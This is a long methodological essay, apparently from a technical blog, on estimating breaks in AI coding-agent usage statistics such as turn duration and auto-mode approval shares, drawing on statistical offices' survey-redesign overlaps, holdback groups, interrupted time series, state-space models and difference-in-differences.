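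Some of the February rebound that Latent Space linked to Opus 4.6 may have come from slow responses rather than bigger jobs. Claude Code launched that model at high effort, and Anthropic later explained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Turn duration includes this thinking time. But fast mode, which launched within days of the model, shortened turns.

A more modest version of Anthropic's conclusion still holds. Turn duration did not simply jump to a new level whenever a stronger model appeared, so something slowed the effect of new models or added to it. Adoption alone could explain the slowing, and a smooth curve is not enough to tell adoption apart from growing trust. The further claim that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them has to rest mainly on other evidence, such as the comparison with METR's tests.

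### A separate series for each model

Publishing the percentile separately for each model would test the argument more directly. Suppose a group of users stays on one model from October to December, and their 99.9th percentile rises from 25 minutes to 35. They then switch to a new model, and the percentile soon reaches 39. Ten of the 14 added minutes came before the switch, so the new model can't explain them. If the percentile had stayed at 25 minutes until the switch and then jumped, capability would look far more important.

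The comparison has to use the same users before and after the switch. People who try a new model in its first week probably run longer turns than average, so a line for all of its users would start high and fall as more typical users arrived. Publishing the effort level and speed for each line would also help, because either can change while the model name stays the same.

Assigning a turn to one model is difficult because several models may share the work. To conserve a Fable allowance in July, Willison (2026) had the main model pass coding work to subagents running on Sonnet or Haiku. The turn began on Fable, but cheaper models wrote most of the code. Claude Code can also switch models during a session. If a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, the program can rerun it on an older Opus model, and the session then continues on that model. Labeling the whole session with its starting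 model would credit Fable with work done by Opus.

This mixing was possible before the period in Anthropic's chart. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Available models* described a mode that used Opus to plan and Sonnet to carry out the plan, and an automatic switch from Opus to Sonnet for some Max users who reached a usage threshold. A careful per-model series would therefore count only turns in which one model did all the work, or report mixed turns separately.

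Researchers outside the companies have to rely on public traces, such as the commits (saved code changes) that agents leave on GitHub. Robbes and colleagues suggest that a study could compare commits made when a new model was available with commits from an earlier period, because models have clear release dates and some agents leave large amounts of data.

Traces often don't record which model an agent used. Copilot offers models from several companies, and its commits don't show which one the developer chose. Comparing commits from before and after a model's release therefore measures the effect of making it available, which is smaller than the effect of using it because not everyone switches. If 30% of commits come from the new model and it makes them 20% larger, the average commit grows by only 6%. The model is easier to identify for some agents. Aider can name the model in its commits,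 and an agent from a model developer, such as Claude Code, most likely runs that developer's own models.

Commits also show the finished work but little about how closely anyone supervised it, so they can't replace a series on turn duration or approvals. Commit series have breaks too. Robbes and colleagues note that Claude Code's workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same day, so a study that compared Claude Code's pull request counts before and after that release would have attributed a product change to the model.

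## Running old and new side by side

Comparing the weeks before and after a change mixes the change's effect with everything else that happened in those weeks. A company can avoid this by running the old and new versions at the same time on similar users. Holidays, price changes and new competitors then affect both groups alike, so any difference beyond chance comes from the version. National statistical offices have long used such overlap periods when changing surveys whose results people compare over decades.

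### How statistical offices do it

If a statistical office changes only how it processes answers, it can process the same answers both ways, much as an AI company can recompute a series from raw events. But if it switches from paper forms to telephone interviews, people may answer differently, and reprocessing cannot recover what they would have said on paper. For such changes, *Quality procedures for survey transitions* (van den Brakel, Smith and Compton, 2008) recommends a parallel run, in which the office uses both methods at the same time on different people.

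The office should choose at random who gets which method. If it tried a new questionnaire only in cities, a difference in the results could come from the cities rather than the questionnaire. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Assigning people at random within each region is better, because differences between regions then don't affect the comparison. An AI company could do the same within each subscription plan.

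In 1998 Statistics Netherlands redesigned its travel survey, whose response rate had fallen to about 55%. The office raised the monthly sample from 13,000 to 14,650 addresses and used the new design for the extra 1,650. After six months it began to reverse the proportions. The new design had a response rate above 70%. If it had failed early on, the office could have kept the old design without a gap in its figures.

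Both this safety and a precise estimate of the break cost money. According to *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017), Australia's statistical office wanted to detect a break of 2.5% in its count of unemployed people, which would have required running the old and new surveys together, both at full size, for 18 months. The table compares this with cheaper options. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated break, and the last column is 2.8 times the standard error.

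| Sample for the new survey | Length of overlap | Standard error | Break detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 18 months | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Half size | 18 months | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Half size | 12 months | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| One-fifth size | 18 months | 2.8% | 7.8% |

Skipping the overlap is the cheapest option and the riskiest. Statistics Netherlands replaced its crime survey in 2005 without an overlap because it couldn't afford one. The number of reported offences jumped while the government was trying to bring crime down, and the office had to estimate the size of the break from the series itself. For later redesigns of that survey, it ran the old and new versions in parallel, at least on a small scale.

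An office also has to keep the new method unchanged during the run, or the results will describe a method it no longer uses. AI companies would find this hard because they update their products so often. A company can get around the problem by giving every unrelated update to both groups, so that the groups still differ only in the change it wants to measure.

Comparing two groups gives only the combined effect of everything that differs between them. To separate the effect of August's free auto mode classifier from that of the new default a week later, Anthropic could have randomly assigned users to four groups that got neither change, only the classifier, only the new default, or both. But only the groups with neither change and both changes can be compared to measure the combined effect directly, so half the users would not have counted toward that estimate.

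### Overlaps in Italy and the Netherlands

Italy replaced its quarterly labor force survey with a continuous one in 2004. *Breaks in the LFS and their treatment* (Discenza, Gallo and colleagues, 2013) reports that the statistical office ran both surveys on different households for five quarters, from the start of 2003 through the first quarter of 2004. It kept publishing the old figures and used the new ones only internally.

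The overlap had to last at least a year because employment is seasonal and the office expected the new survey to show a different seasonal pattern. The same could be true of agent use. An overlap held only in September can't show whether two versions differ during the holidays, when people may run more hobby projects.

The office used the five pairs of estimates to recalculate 45 earlier quarters. It also used the overlap to fine-tune the new survey, which van den Brakel and colleagues advise against in their 2008 paper. If the survey was still changing in early 2003, the gaps between the paired estimates do not all measure the same difference.

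Repeating an overlap can show whether the gap is stable. In early 2005, 61.8% of respondents to an established Dutch survey were satisfied with how the police had treated them, compared with 52.4% in its planned replacement. Because of this 9.4-point gap, the interior ministry, which used the old survey to evaluate the police, continued it for another year. In 2006 the gap was 8.3 points. The standard errors were 1.6 and 1.0 points, so chance could easily explain the change.

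### The American estimate that did not hold up

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. Before introducing a new computerized questionnaire in January 1994, the government tested it for 18 months on a separate sample of 12,000 households a month. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the unemployment rate in 1993 averaged 0.45 percentage points higher in this test than in the regular survey. *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* (Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb) rounds the difference to 0.5 and gives a range of 0.1 to 0.7 for individual months. The government therefore expected the new questionnaire to raise the official rate by about half a point.

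In January 1994 the Current Population Survey (CPS) switched to the new questionnaire, and the parallel survey switched to the old one. If the new questionnaire raised measured unemployment, the parallel survey's rate should then have dropped below the CPS rate, but it stayed higher. *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) concluded that something else about the parallel survey had raised its rate all along.

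The model splits the gap into an effect of the questionnaire and an effect of the parallel survey. Only the questionnaire effect moves when the questionnaire is swapped.

| Period | Regular survey | Parallel survey | Parallel rate minus regular rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1992 to December 1993 | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | 0.41 + 0.08 = 0.49 |
| January to May 1994 | New questionnaire | Old questionnaire | 0.41 − 0.08 = 0.33 |

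The estimated effect of the questionnaire is 0.08 points, with a standard error of about the same size, so the true effect could be zero. The other 0.41 points, more than four-fifths of the original gap, came from the parallel survey itself. A separate estimate of the new method's effect, based on payroll and unemployment insurance data, was also about 0.08 points.

The cause of the 0.41 points is uncertain. The parallel survey borrowed its sample design from a crime survey, so its households may have differed from those in the regular survey. Its interviewers also had smaller caseloads, which gave them more time to pursue people who had not responded. People may also behave differently when they know they are part of an experiment.

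The overall effect was small, but the new questionnaire raised the measured unemployment rate of people aged 65 and over by about 1.5 points, from a 1993 average of 3.2%. A company should therefore compare results for important groups, such as new users, even if the overall gap is close to zero.

An AI company could repeat the American mistake by comparing volunteers for a research preview with everyone else. The volunteers may delegate more than other people whichever version they use. Swapping the versions between the groups would help reveal this, but people might carry habits from one version to the other. When the parallel survey returned to the old questionnaire, 88% of its households had already answered the new one. Polivka and Miller saw no sign that this affected the results. Agent users may be different, because someone who has learned to hand over big jobs may keep doing so after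 returning to the old version.

### Four kinds of overlap for agents

| Overlap | Change it can measure | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Log every turn or prompt under both definitions | A new definition or counting rule | The new client no longer records what the old definition needs |
| Score the same sessions with both classifiers | A new labeling model | The provider has retired the old model, or the company has deleted the sessions |
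| Keep a random holdback group on the old default | A new default or interface | Urgent safety fixes, administrators' settings, users who change the setting themselves |
| Assign users at random to the old or new model | A new model, including how people adapt to it | The old model is no longer available, or users move between models |

Logging turn duration under both definitions is the easiest way to run old and new side by side. If the client records when the main conversation stops and when the last subagent finishes, the company can compute both durations for every turn, so it doesn't need random groups. But it can't tell from the two figures whether people delegate differently once subagents run in the background. The company should also wait until most users have the client that records both times, because people who update early may use agents differently.

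Italy's labor force survey did something similar to scoring sessions twice. From 2008 to 2010, it gave each worker's industry a code in both the old and new classifications. When the classification of occupations changed in 2011, the statistics office instead added the old codes afterward. It checked these against the original codes for people who had not changed jobs since 2010, and 89.7% matched. An AI company can similarly check its old classifier by rerunning it on sessions it labeled months ago. If many labels differ, the classifier no longer provides a reliable link to earlier data.

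A holdback group measures the effect of a new default only if the analyst counts every user in the group the company assigned them to. Suppose 1,000 users stay on manual approval by default (the holdback group) and 1,000 others get auto mode by default. After a month, 400 people in the holdback group and 820 in the auto mode group work without approving each action, a difference of 42 points. Another 80 people in the auto mode group tried it and switched back. If the analyst leaves those 80 out, the share becomes 820 out of 920, or 89%, and the estimated effect rises to 49 points. The estimate should include them because switching back is part of how users respond to a new default.

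Holdback users can also switch to the new mode on their own. If publicity about auto mode leads another 100 of them to turn it on, the difference falls from 42 to 32 points. The 32-point difference measures what the default adds to the effect of the publicity, which is less than the full jump in the published series.

Safety can be a reason not to have a holdback group. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, so the company might be reluctant to keep people on manual approval just to measure a break. If a security flaw affects only the old version, the company has to repair that version too or end the overlap early. The data collected before then remain usable.

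Even when users are randomly assigned to models, they can often choose a different one by name, and a safety classifier can move a session to another model. The old model may also become unavailable, as Fable 5 did for a time. If teammates on different models share a budget and the new model uses it up faster, those on the old model may run out sooner, which shortens their turns too. Assigning each team to a single model avoids this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

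### How many users it takes

Suppose each user counts once, according to whether their first session of the week ran without a person approving each action. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' shares is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of users. For two equal groups with shares near p, the number of users each group needs in order to detect a difference d is about

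n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d (80% power). To detect a 2-point difference around a share of 40%, a company needs about 9,400 users per group, which gives a standard error of 0.71 points.

| Difference to detect, around 40% | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 37,700 |
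| 2 points | 9,400 |
| 5 points | 1,500 |
| 10 points | 380 |

A new default may have such a large effect that a small holdback group is enough. If the shares are 40% and 82%, with 500 users per group, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the company could estimate the 42-point jump to within about 5.5 points.

The two groups don't have to be the same size. If a company moves millions of people to a new version, chance hardly affects the share measured in that group, so keeping about 4,700 users on the old version is enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. A small holdback group also means fewer people have to wait for the new version.

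Comparing rare long turns requires much more data. If the tail of turn durations is as steep as in Jellyfish's logs, detecting a 10% difference in the 99.9th percentile takes about 500,000 turns per group, even if the turns are independent. Only about 500 turns in each group are longer than that percentile, and the estimate depends mostly on them.

### Why sessions are not independent

The 9,400 in the calculation are users, not sessions. A developer who uses auto mode on Monday will probably use it again on Tuesday, so the second session adds little information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's sessions are, from 0 if they are no more alike than sessions from different people to 1 if they are identical. With m sessions per user, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with the same number of independent sessions.

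With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.6, this factor is 12.4. A group of 9,400 sessions from 470 users then contains about as much information as 760 independent sessions, and the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points instead of 0.7. An analyst who treated the sessions as independent would find a statistically significant difference 58% of the time even if the two versions were identical.

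Collecting more sessions from each person helps only a little. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 5,800 users if 20 sessions were averaged for each, down from 9,400. The reduction is even smaller for people who almost never change mode.

If an administrator sets the mode for a whole company, the company should count as one unit, however many employees it has. Surveys can also have many interviews but few units. Smith, van den Brakel and Horsfield (2024) calculated in *Estimation of Discontinuities from the Introduction of Tablet Based Data Collection* that a 10% test group in the UK's survey of international travelers would contain about 2,500 interviews, but only 20 interviewers or 5 sites.

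The UK's statistical office decided that random assignment would disrupt the fieldwork too much, so it introduced tablets at one location after another between September 2017 and April 2018. AI companies also release new versions in stages, and can more easily choose at random who gets them first. The people still waiting serve as a comparison group until the rollout ends.

### How long to run it

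People need time to adapt to a new method. Van den Brakel and colleagues (2008) warn that a statistical office may have to discard the first results of a parallel run because the interviewers are still learning. Users of agents may keep learning for months. The auto-approve share in Anthropic's February study rose over hundreds of sessions, but someone who runs five sessions a day would complete only 70 in a two-week overlap.

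A short overlap can show an effect in the wrong direction. Suppose a new model finishes the same jobs 10% faster, but people who have it give it jobs that get 2% longer each week. After two weeks, their turns are 6% shorter than those of people on the old model. After twelve weeks, they are 14% longer. A company that ended the overlap after two weeks would expect the new model to lower the series, but it would raise the series within a few months.

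Existing users bring habits from the old version, so the overlap should also include people who have just signed up. Only they can show how people learn when they start with the new default. A company that doesn't want to delay a release could give the new version to nearly everyone at once and keep a few thousand existing and new users on the old version for several months.

### A reviewer overlap for an interviewing agent

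*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) used an overlap between human reviewers to correct the scores of Zara, a working agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. The study concerns reliability rather than autonomy, but a change of reviewer affects a series in the same way as a change of classifier. The paper recommends treating each version of an AI judge as a separate reviewer.

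Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as latency and conversation structure. The average of the nine scores forms an index, measured in standard deviations. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and began scoring roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in one batch.

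B was much stricter than A, scoring 0.79 standard deviations lower on average within the same batches. The two reviewers scored different recordings, so this comparison assumes that B didn't get harder interviews. The batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%.

B's arrival hid almost all of the agent's improvement. The raw index rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for the reviewers it rose by 0.102, with a standard error of 0.021. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%. B's strictness therefore lowered the average by 0.34 (43% of 0.79) compared with 9 May, when A worked alone. Between those dates, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by 0.13.

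The smoothed index rose by 0.53 over the whole period. If micro1 had replaced A with B outright, that improvement would have appeared as a decline of about 0.26. Without an overlap, nobody could have told from the scores alone whether the reviewer or the agent had caused the decline.

The adjustment assumes that B was equally strict in every batch. To test this, the authors calculated the gap separately for each of the nine batches that A and B shared. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.90. If the true gap had been constant, chance would have produced this much variation only about 1.5% of the time (Q = 19.0, p = 0.015). The authors therefore concluded that the gap was not exactly constant, but they consider a constant gap a good enough approximation for trends over several months, because the variation is small compared with the gap and shows no trend.

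A correction based on a gap of 0.79 is a poor approximation for single batches. On 1 June the gap was 0.53 and B scored about half the recordings, so the correction made the adjusted score about 0.13 too high. The largest jump in the adjusted index was 0.34, between 21 May and 1 June. Differences in B's strictness could account for roughly 0.08 of that jump, although the gap in any one batch is uncertain.

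A's scores alone give a trend of 0.124 a month, without any assumption about B. This is good evidence that the adjustment did not create the improvement. But A could still have become more lenient over the summer, and if B did too by the same amount, the gap between their scores would not show it.

The gap also depended on what the reviewers were judging. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency, where a reviewer must decide how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. B was more lenient on critical failures, with a flag rate 2.2 percentage points lower than A's. A company that replaces a classifier should likewise measure the gap separately for each label.

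The overlap could not show why the agent improved. Around an update on 12 April, the index rose by 0.20, but critical failures also rose by 4.7 points. The p-value for the rise in the index is 0.008 if the analysis treats recordings as independent and 0.29 if it allows for similarity between recordings in the same batch. The index also moved between updates. After an estimated five weeks without new scores (plausible range 1 to 21 weeks), micro1 could no longer have told whether a change as large as April's had occurred.

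The people Zara interviewed changed as well. Software roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. The study also didn't include a comparison group of interviews without evaluation, so it can't show that evaluating the agent made it better. Support ticket counts, which the reviewers had no influence on, do back up the improvement. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

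## Estimating the size of a break with a known date

An analyst who knows the date of a change can estimate the size of the break by comparing the series with an estimate of what it would have done without the change. One way to make that estimate is to extend the earlier trend past the date. Another is to use data from people who were still on the old version, which isn't possible if the company moved everyone at once.

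### Continuing the old trend

Interrupted time series regression fits one straight line before the change and another after it. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, write it as

y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D(t) + β₃(t − T)D(t) + ε(t)

The last column below gives values for a made-up auto-approve share that changes in week 20.

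| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| y(t) | The value in week t | Auto-approve share |
| T | The week of the change | 20 |
| D(t) | 0 before week T, 1 from week T onward | |
| β₀ | The level in week 0 | 30% |
| β₁ | Weekly growth before the change | 0.5 points |
| β₂ | The level shift at the change | 6 points |
| β₃ | The change in weekly growth | 0.3 points |
| ε(t) | The distance between the value and the fitted line | |

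The old trend would have reached 40% in week 20 and 45% in week 30. The fitted line is at 46% and 54% in those weeks, so the estimated effect, which is the gap between the two, is 6 points at first and 9 points ten weeks later. This estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

Some analysts write the slope term as β₃tD(t), without subtracting T. The fitted lines are the same, but β₂ is now the gap between the lines for before and after the break at week 0, not week 20. In the example, β₂ would be 6 − 0.3 × 20 = 0, and an analyst who read it as the level shift would report no shift. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) uses this form and still calls β₂ the level change. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* (2024)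 reports that, of 60 studies of medicine use that reported their model and interpreted its coefficients, 15 got the level change wrong for this reason.

Analysts should follow the tutorial's advice to choose the shape of the break in advance from what they know about the change, because trying several shapes and keeping the best fit makes chance movements look like effects. The tutorial's example is Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. The researchers assumed a level shift because the acute heart risks of passive smoking fade quickly, and they estimated an 11% drop in hospital admissions for acute coronary events (95% interval 8% to 14%). But Italian hospitals had been adopting a new blood test for these events since 2000, which could have changed how many they recorded.

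### Autocorrelation

Neighboring weeks tend to resemble each other, partly because mostly the same people are using the agent. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and a simple model of it is

ε(t) = ρε(t − 1) + w(t)

where ρ is the correlation between one week's error and the next, and w(t) is new random noise. Ordinary regression treats each week as independent evidence and therefore understates the uncertainty. For the mean of a long series,

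true standard error ≈ naive standard error × √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

If the correlation between consecutive weeks is 0.7, the true standard error is about 2.4 times the naive one, and a year of weekly values contains about as much information as nine independent weeks. The exact factor for a break depends on the model and the length of the series. If it were also 2.4, a 3-point break with a naive standard error of 1 point would have a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.7 points, instead of 1 to 5.

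Rolling averages add autocorrelation. Two consecutive seven-day averages share six days, so their correlation is 0.86 even if the days are independent. An analyst should fit the raw daily values, or one value per week, rather than the smoothed curve that a company publishes.

Tests for autocorrelation often miss it. In simulations by Turner and colleagues, the common Durbin–Watson test detected an autocorrelation of 0.2 in only 7% of series with 48 points. With 24 points, it detected an autocorrelation of 0.8 in only 26% of series. For series of 12 points or more, they prefer restricted maximum likelihood, which underestimates autocorrelation less than the other methods do. They warn, however, that confidence intervals will generally still be too narrow.

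The choice of statistical method can change the conclusion. On one set of hospital infection data, different methods gave p-values from 0.002 to 0.095 for the same drop. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, reanalyzed 190 published series and found that, depending on the pair, two methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4% to 25% of the series.

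### Letting the trend drift

A straight line is a doubtful model for an autonomy series, since users keep learning and the product keeps improving. A state-space model lets the trend change direction gradually. The version that van den Brakel and Roels (2010), in *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities*, apply to surveys has three equations:

y(t) = L(t) + δx(t) + ε(t)

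L(t) = L(t − 1) + R(t − 1)

R(t) = R(t − 1) + η(t)

L(t) is the level of the trend, R(t) is its growth from one period to the next, and η(t) is a random change in that growth. The intervention variable x(t) is 0 before the change and 1 afterward, δ is the size of the break, and ε(t) is noise. For a slope change, x(t) is instead 1, 2, 3 and so on from the date of the change. If η(t) is always zero, the trend is a straight line. The more η(t) varies, the more the trend can bend. The analyst estimates how much η(t) varies from the data, then uses an algorithm called the Kalman filter to estimate the trend and the break together.

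The trend in this model can bend but not jump, because L(t) has no random term of its own. The break can be identified because any sudden, lasting shift must therefore come from δ. If there is only one value after the change, δ absorbs it entirely, so the analyst learns nothing about the trend from that value.

A gradual break is harder to identify because the trend can bend to follow it. If the analyst knows how fast people moved to the new version, x(t) can rise from 0 to 1 with the share who have moved. Smith and colleagues did this for the UK travel survey's switch to tablets, using a different x(t) for each series. In March 2018, tablets covered 76% of overseas residents' visits to the UK but 59% of their spending there. For the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, x(t) should follow the share of very long turns on the new client, which may differ from the share of users who have it.

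Even a good model needs time after a break to estimate its size. In a simulation based on Australia's labor force survey, van den Brakel and colleagues found that the estimate took about 12 months to settle without an overlap between the old and new surveys. For the unemployment count, the standard error of the estimate leveled off at about 1.2%, above the 0.9% that the statistical office wanted. Zhang, van den Brakel and Tam (2019), in *Using state space models as a statistical impact measurement of survey redesigns*, define the smallest detectable break as 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.4% here, and an analyst would still miss a break of that size half the time. They rate phasing in a new survey without an overlap as the riskiest of their options. The risk is greater for agents because few products go 12 months without another large change.

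### A published estimate

At the end of 2004, Statistics Netherlands replaced a year-round face-to-face survey with a telephone survey held each autumn. The two surveys did not overlap, partly because of the cost of running both. Van den Brakel and Roels estimated the breaks from eight annual values before the change and up to three after it.

The estimated break in the share of people who had contact with their neighbors at least once a week was 4.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.93 and a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 6.3 points. The estimate made a year earlier, from a series with one fewer value, was 5.0 points. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the standard error, because in simulations of similar series with a known break of 4.5 points, the estimates averaged 4.3 and had a standard deviation of 1.2.

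The estimated break was less stable in another series, the share of people who always separated their chemical waste. It fell from 4.3 to 3.1 percentage points when the third year's data was added, and its standard error rose from 1.07 to 1.44. An AI company that corrects its series soon after a change should expect to revise the correction.

In the simulations, lengthening the series from 11 to 44 years reduced the standard error of the estimated break by more than half where the trend was straight, but by only 13% where it drifted most. If the trend drifts, values from long ago provide little information about the level of the series just before the change.

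Analysts can gain some precision by estimating related breaks together. In a survey, the shares of people in each answer category add up to 100%, so the breaks in those shares must add up to zero. With this restriction, the standard error of the estimated break in weekly contact with neighbors fell from 1.20 to 0.93. The same restriction would apply to the shares of sessions in manual, auto and bypass mode, which also add up to 100%.

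A partial overlap also helps. *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities* (Van den Brakel and Krieg, 2015) describes a Dutch labor survey that interviews each household five times. When Statistics Netherlands redesigned the survey in 2010, it ran an overlap only for the first interview and used an intervention model for the other four. In the overlap, unemployment estimates from the new design were 55,000 higher on average, with a standard error of 17,000, though the monthly differences ranged from 1,000 to 110,000. An AI company could run an overlap on one subscription plan and model the breaks in the others.

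### Other changes at the same time

Both the regression and the state-space model assume that nothing else moved the series at the date of the change. If something did, the estimated break includes its effect. Neither a small standard error nor a good fit rules this out.

Frequent releases make the assumption hard to defend. Auto mode's free classifier, its new default and automatic continuation after usage limits all arrived within ten days in August 2026. The analyst could add a separate x(t) for each change, but in weekly data these variables would differ in only one or two values, too few to separate the effects.

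Holidays cause a similar problem. Estimating a seasonal pattern requires several years of data, but the public part of Anthropic's series covers less than five months. Mid-August is also a bad time for a before-and-after comparison because many people return from vacation in the following weeks.

A burst of new users is more of a problem than steady growth, which the old trend already includes. Suppose established users skip approvals in 40% of sessions and newcomers in 20%. If publicity about a release raises newcomers from 10% to 30% of all sessions, the overall share falls from 38% to 34%, and the estimated break includes those 4 points. Following only people who joined well before the release avoids this.

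A change that is later reversed provides better evidence. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest withdrawing an intervention, where possible, to see whether its effect disappears. Companies affected by the temporary auto mode default for non-interactive runs could check this in their own logs.

### Using groups that changed later

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that got the new version. Suppose a company changes the default on some plans in August and on others in late September. In early September, the auto-approve shares look like this:

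| Plans | Before August | Early September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed in August | 40% | 82% | 42 points |
| Not yet changed | 35% | 38% | 3 points |

The estimated break is (82 − 40) − (38 − 35) = 39 points. The 3-point rise on the later plans is an estimate of the effect of everything other than the new default, such as a new model or the end of the holidays. Without the new default, the early plans would have reached about 43%.

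The parallel trends assumption is that, without the change, both groups would have moved by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Whether it holds depends on the scale. If the longest turns grow from 20 to 22 minutes in the comparison group, a group that starts at 40 minutes would reach 42 if growth is additive and 44 if it is proportional. Comparing logarithms, which assumes proportional growth, is usually better for durations. The choice of scale hardly matters in the auto-approve example, because even on a log-odds scale the early plans would have reached 43%.

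### Are Enterprise users a fair comparison?

Enterprise customers got auto mode as the default about six weeks after individual subscribers and Team customers, so Enterprise users could serve as the comparison group for those weeks.

Enterprise customers differ from individual subscribers in ways that could make their trends diverge. Individuals probably run more hobby projects, so vacations and the start of the academic year may affect their usage differently. Changes to subscription limits may not affect companies that pay per token. Administrators can also set the mode for a whole company, so one decision at a large customer could move the Enterprise share by several percentage points.

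As in a holdback group, publicity may also have led some Enterprise users to turn auto mode on. If publicity caused 2 points of the comparison group's 3-point increase, the ordinary increase was 1 point and the full effect on the early plans was 41 points. Administrators who knew their own default would soon change could have switched early or pinned manual mode, which would bias the comparison in either direction.

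Team customers are probably more like Enterprise customers, because both use the agent at work and have administrators. Comparing these two groups would remove much of the difference between work and hobby use, but it would estimate the break only for Team customers.

Enterprise users are a good enough comparison group, even for individual users, when the jump is 39 points, because the two groups would have to diverge by an implausible amount in a few weeks to explain most of it. A difference in vacation habits could easily produce a 3% change in turn duration, so Enterprise users would be a poor comparison group for a change that small.

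This comparison works only until Enterprise users also get the new default. Suppose that by late October the early plans are at 83% and the Enterprise share has jumped to 76%. An analyst who still treated Enterprise users as unchanged would estimate the break at only (83 − 40) − (76 − 35) = 2 points.

The early plans could then serve as the comparison group for the Enterprise change only if their own response had finished. If their share were still rising by 1 point a week because people kept accepting the prompt to switch, comparing the four weeks before and after the Enterprise change would underestimate that break by about 4 points. The two-way fixed effects model, a standard regression for this kind of data, can include such comparisons without the analyst noticing. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, by Chiu, Lan and colleagues, discusses the model's limits when effects vary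 and when trends are not parallel.

### Placebo dates and pre-trend checks

A placebo date shows how large an effect the method can estimate when the default did not change. The analyst pretends that the default changed on some earlier date and repeats the whole calculation, using only data from before the real change. Suppose 20 placebo dates give estimates between −4 and 5 points. An estimate of 39 points for the real date would then be far outside the range that ordinary weeks produce. An estimate of 3 points would be weak evidence of a break if 6 of the 20 placebo estimates were at least that large in either direction.

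The 20 results are not independent because their windows overlap. If the dates are a week apart and each calculation uses four weeks on either side, the windows span 27 weeks, which is only enough for three eight-week windows that don't overlap. It is also hard to find a stretch of Claude Code's history without releases. The analyst should exclude dates near changes to permission modes but can keep dates near routine releases, because the results then reflect how much those releases normally move the estimate.

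The analyst can also test a measure that the change should not affect. For example, a new permission default should have little effect on the length of the first message in a session. If this length jumped on 14 August, the mix of users or tasks probably changed that day as well.

A pre-trend check tests whether the two groups moved in parallel before the change. In the example, the early plans were 5 points above the later ones just before August. The comparison would be more credible if that gap had been steady for months. If it had instead been widening by half a point a week, it would have grown by 2 points between the four weeks before the change and the four weeks after it, even without the change. The estimated break should then be 37 points instead of 39.

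If the check fails, the simple difference mixes the break with a trend already under way. The analyst can look for a better comparison group or subtract the earlier divergence, though subtracting it assumes the divergence would have continued at the same rate. If neither approach is convincing, the analyst should report a range. Here, a range of 37 to 39 points would be precise enough for most purposes. If the estimated break were 3 points, the same divergence would leave a range of 1 to 3 points, and the analyst could say little about the size of the break.

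Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. With only a few noisy weeks of data, the check can easily miss a divergence of half a point a week, and it can't detect something that affected only one group on the day of the change. A pass is even weaker evidence if the analyst tried several comparison groups and kept the one that passed.

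## Finding breaks that nobody recorded

An analyst needs the date of a break to estimate its size, but some changes never appear in a changelog. In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. According to InfoQ (2025), the problem first looked like normal variation in performance. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's dates for two of the faults, 5 August to 4 September and 26 August to 5 September. The release notes for a client program wouldn't normally mention either fault. An analyst who suspects such a change has to search the series itself.

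### Testing one date and then every date

The Chow test, which dates from 1960, compares two ways of fitting the series. One uses a single model for all weeks, and the other uses separate models before and after a chosen date. The test statistic is

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/p] / [RSS₂/(n − 2p)]

where RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors with one model, RSS₂ is the sum with two, p is the number of coefficients in each model, and n is the number of weeks.

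Suppose the auto-approve share averages 40% in the first half of a year and 41.5% in the second, and weekly values vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each model is just an average, p is 1 and F is about 7.3. Without a break, F would exceed roughly 3.8 only 5% of the time, so the test finds a break. The test assumes that the weekly errors are independent and equally large on both sides of the date, and that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data.

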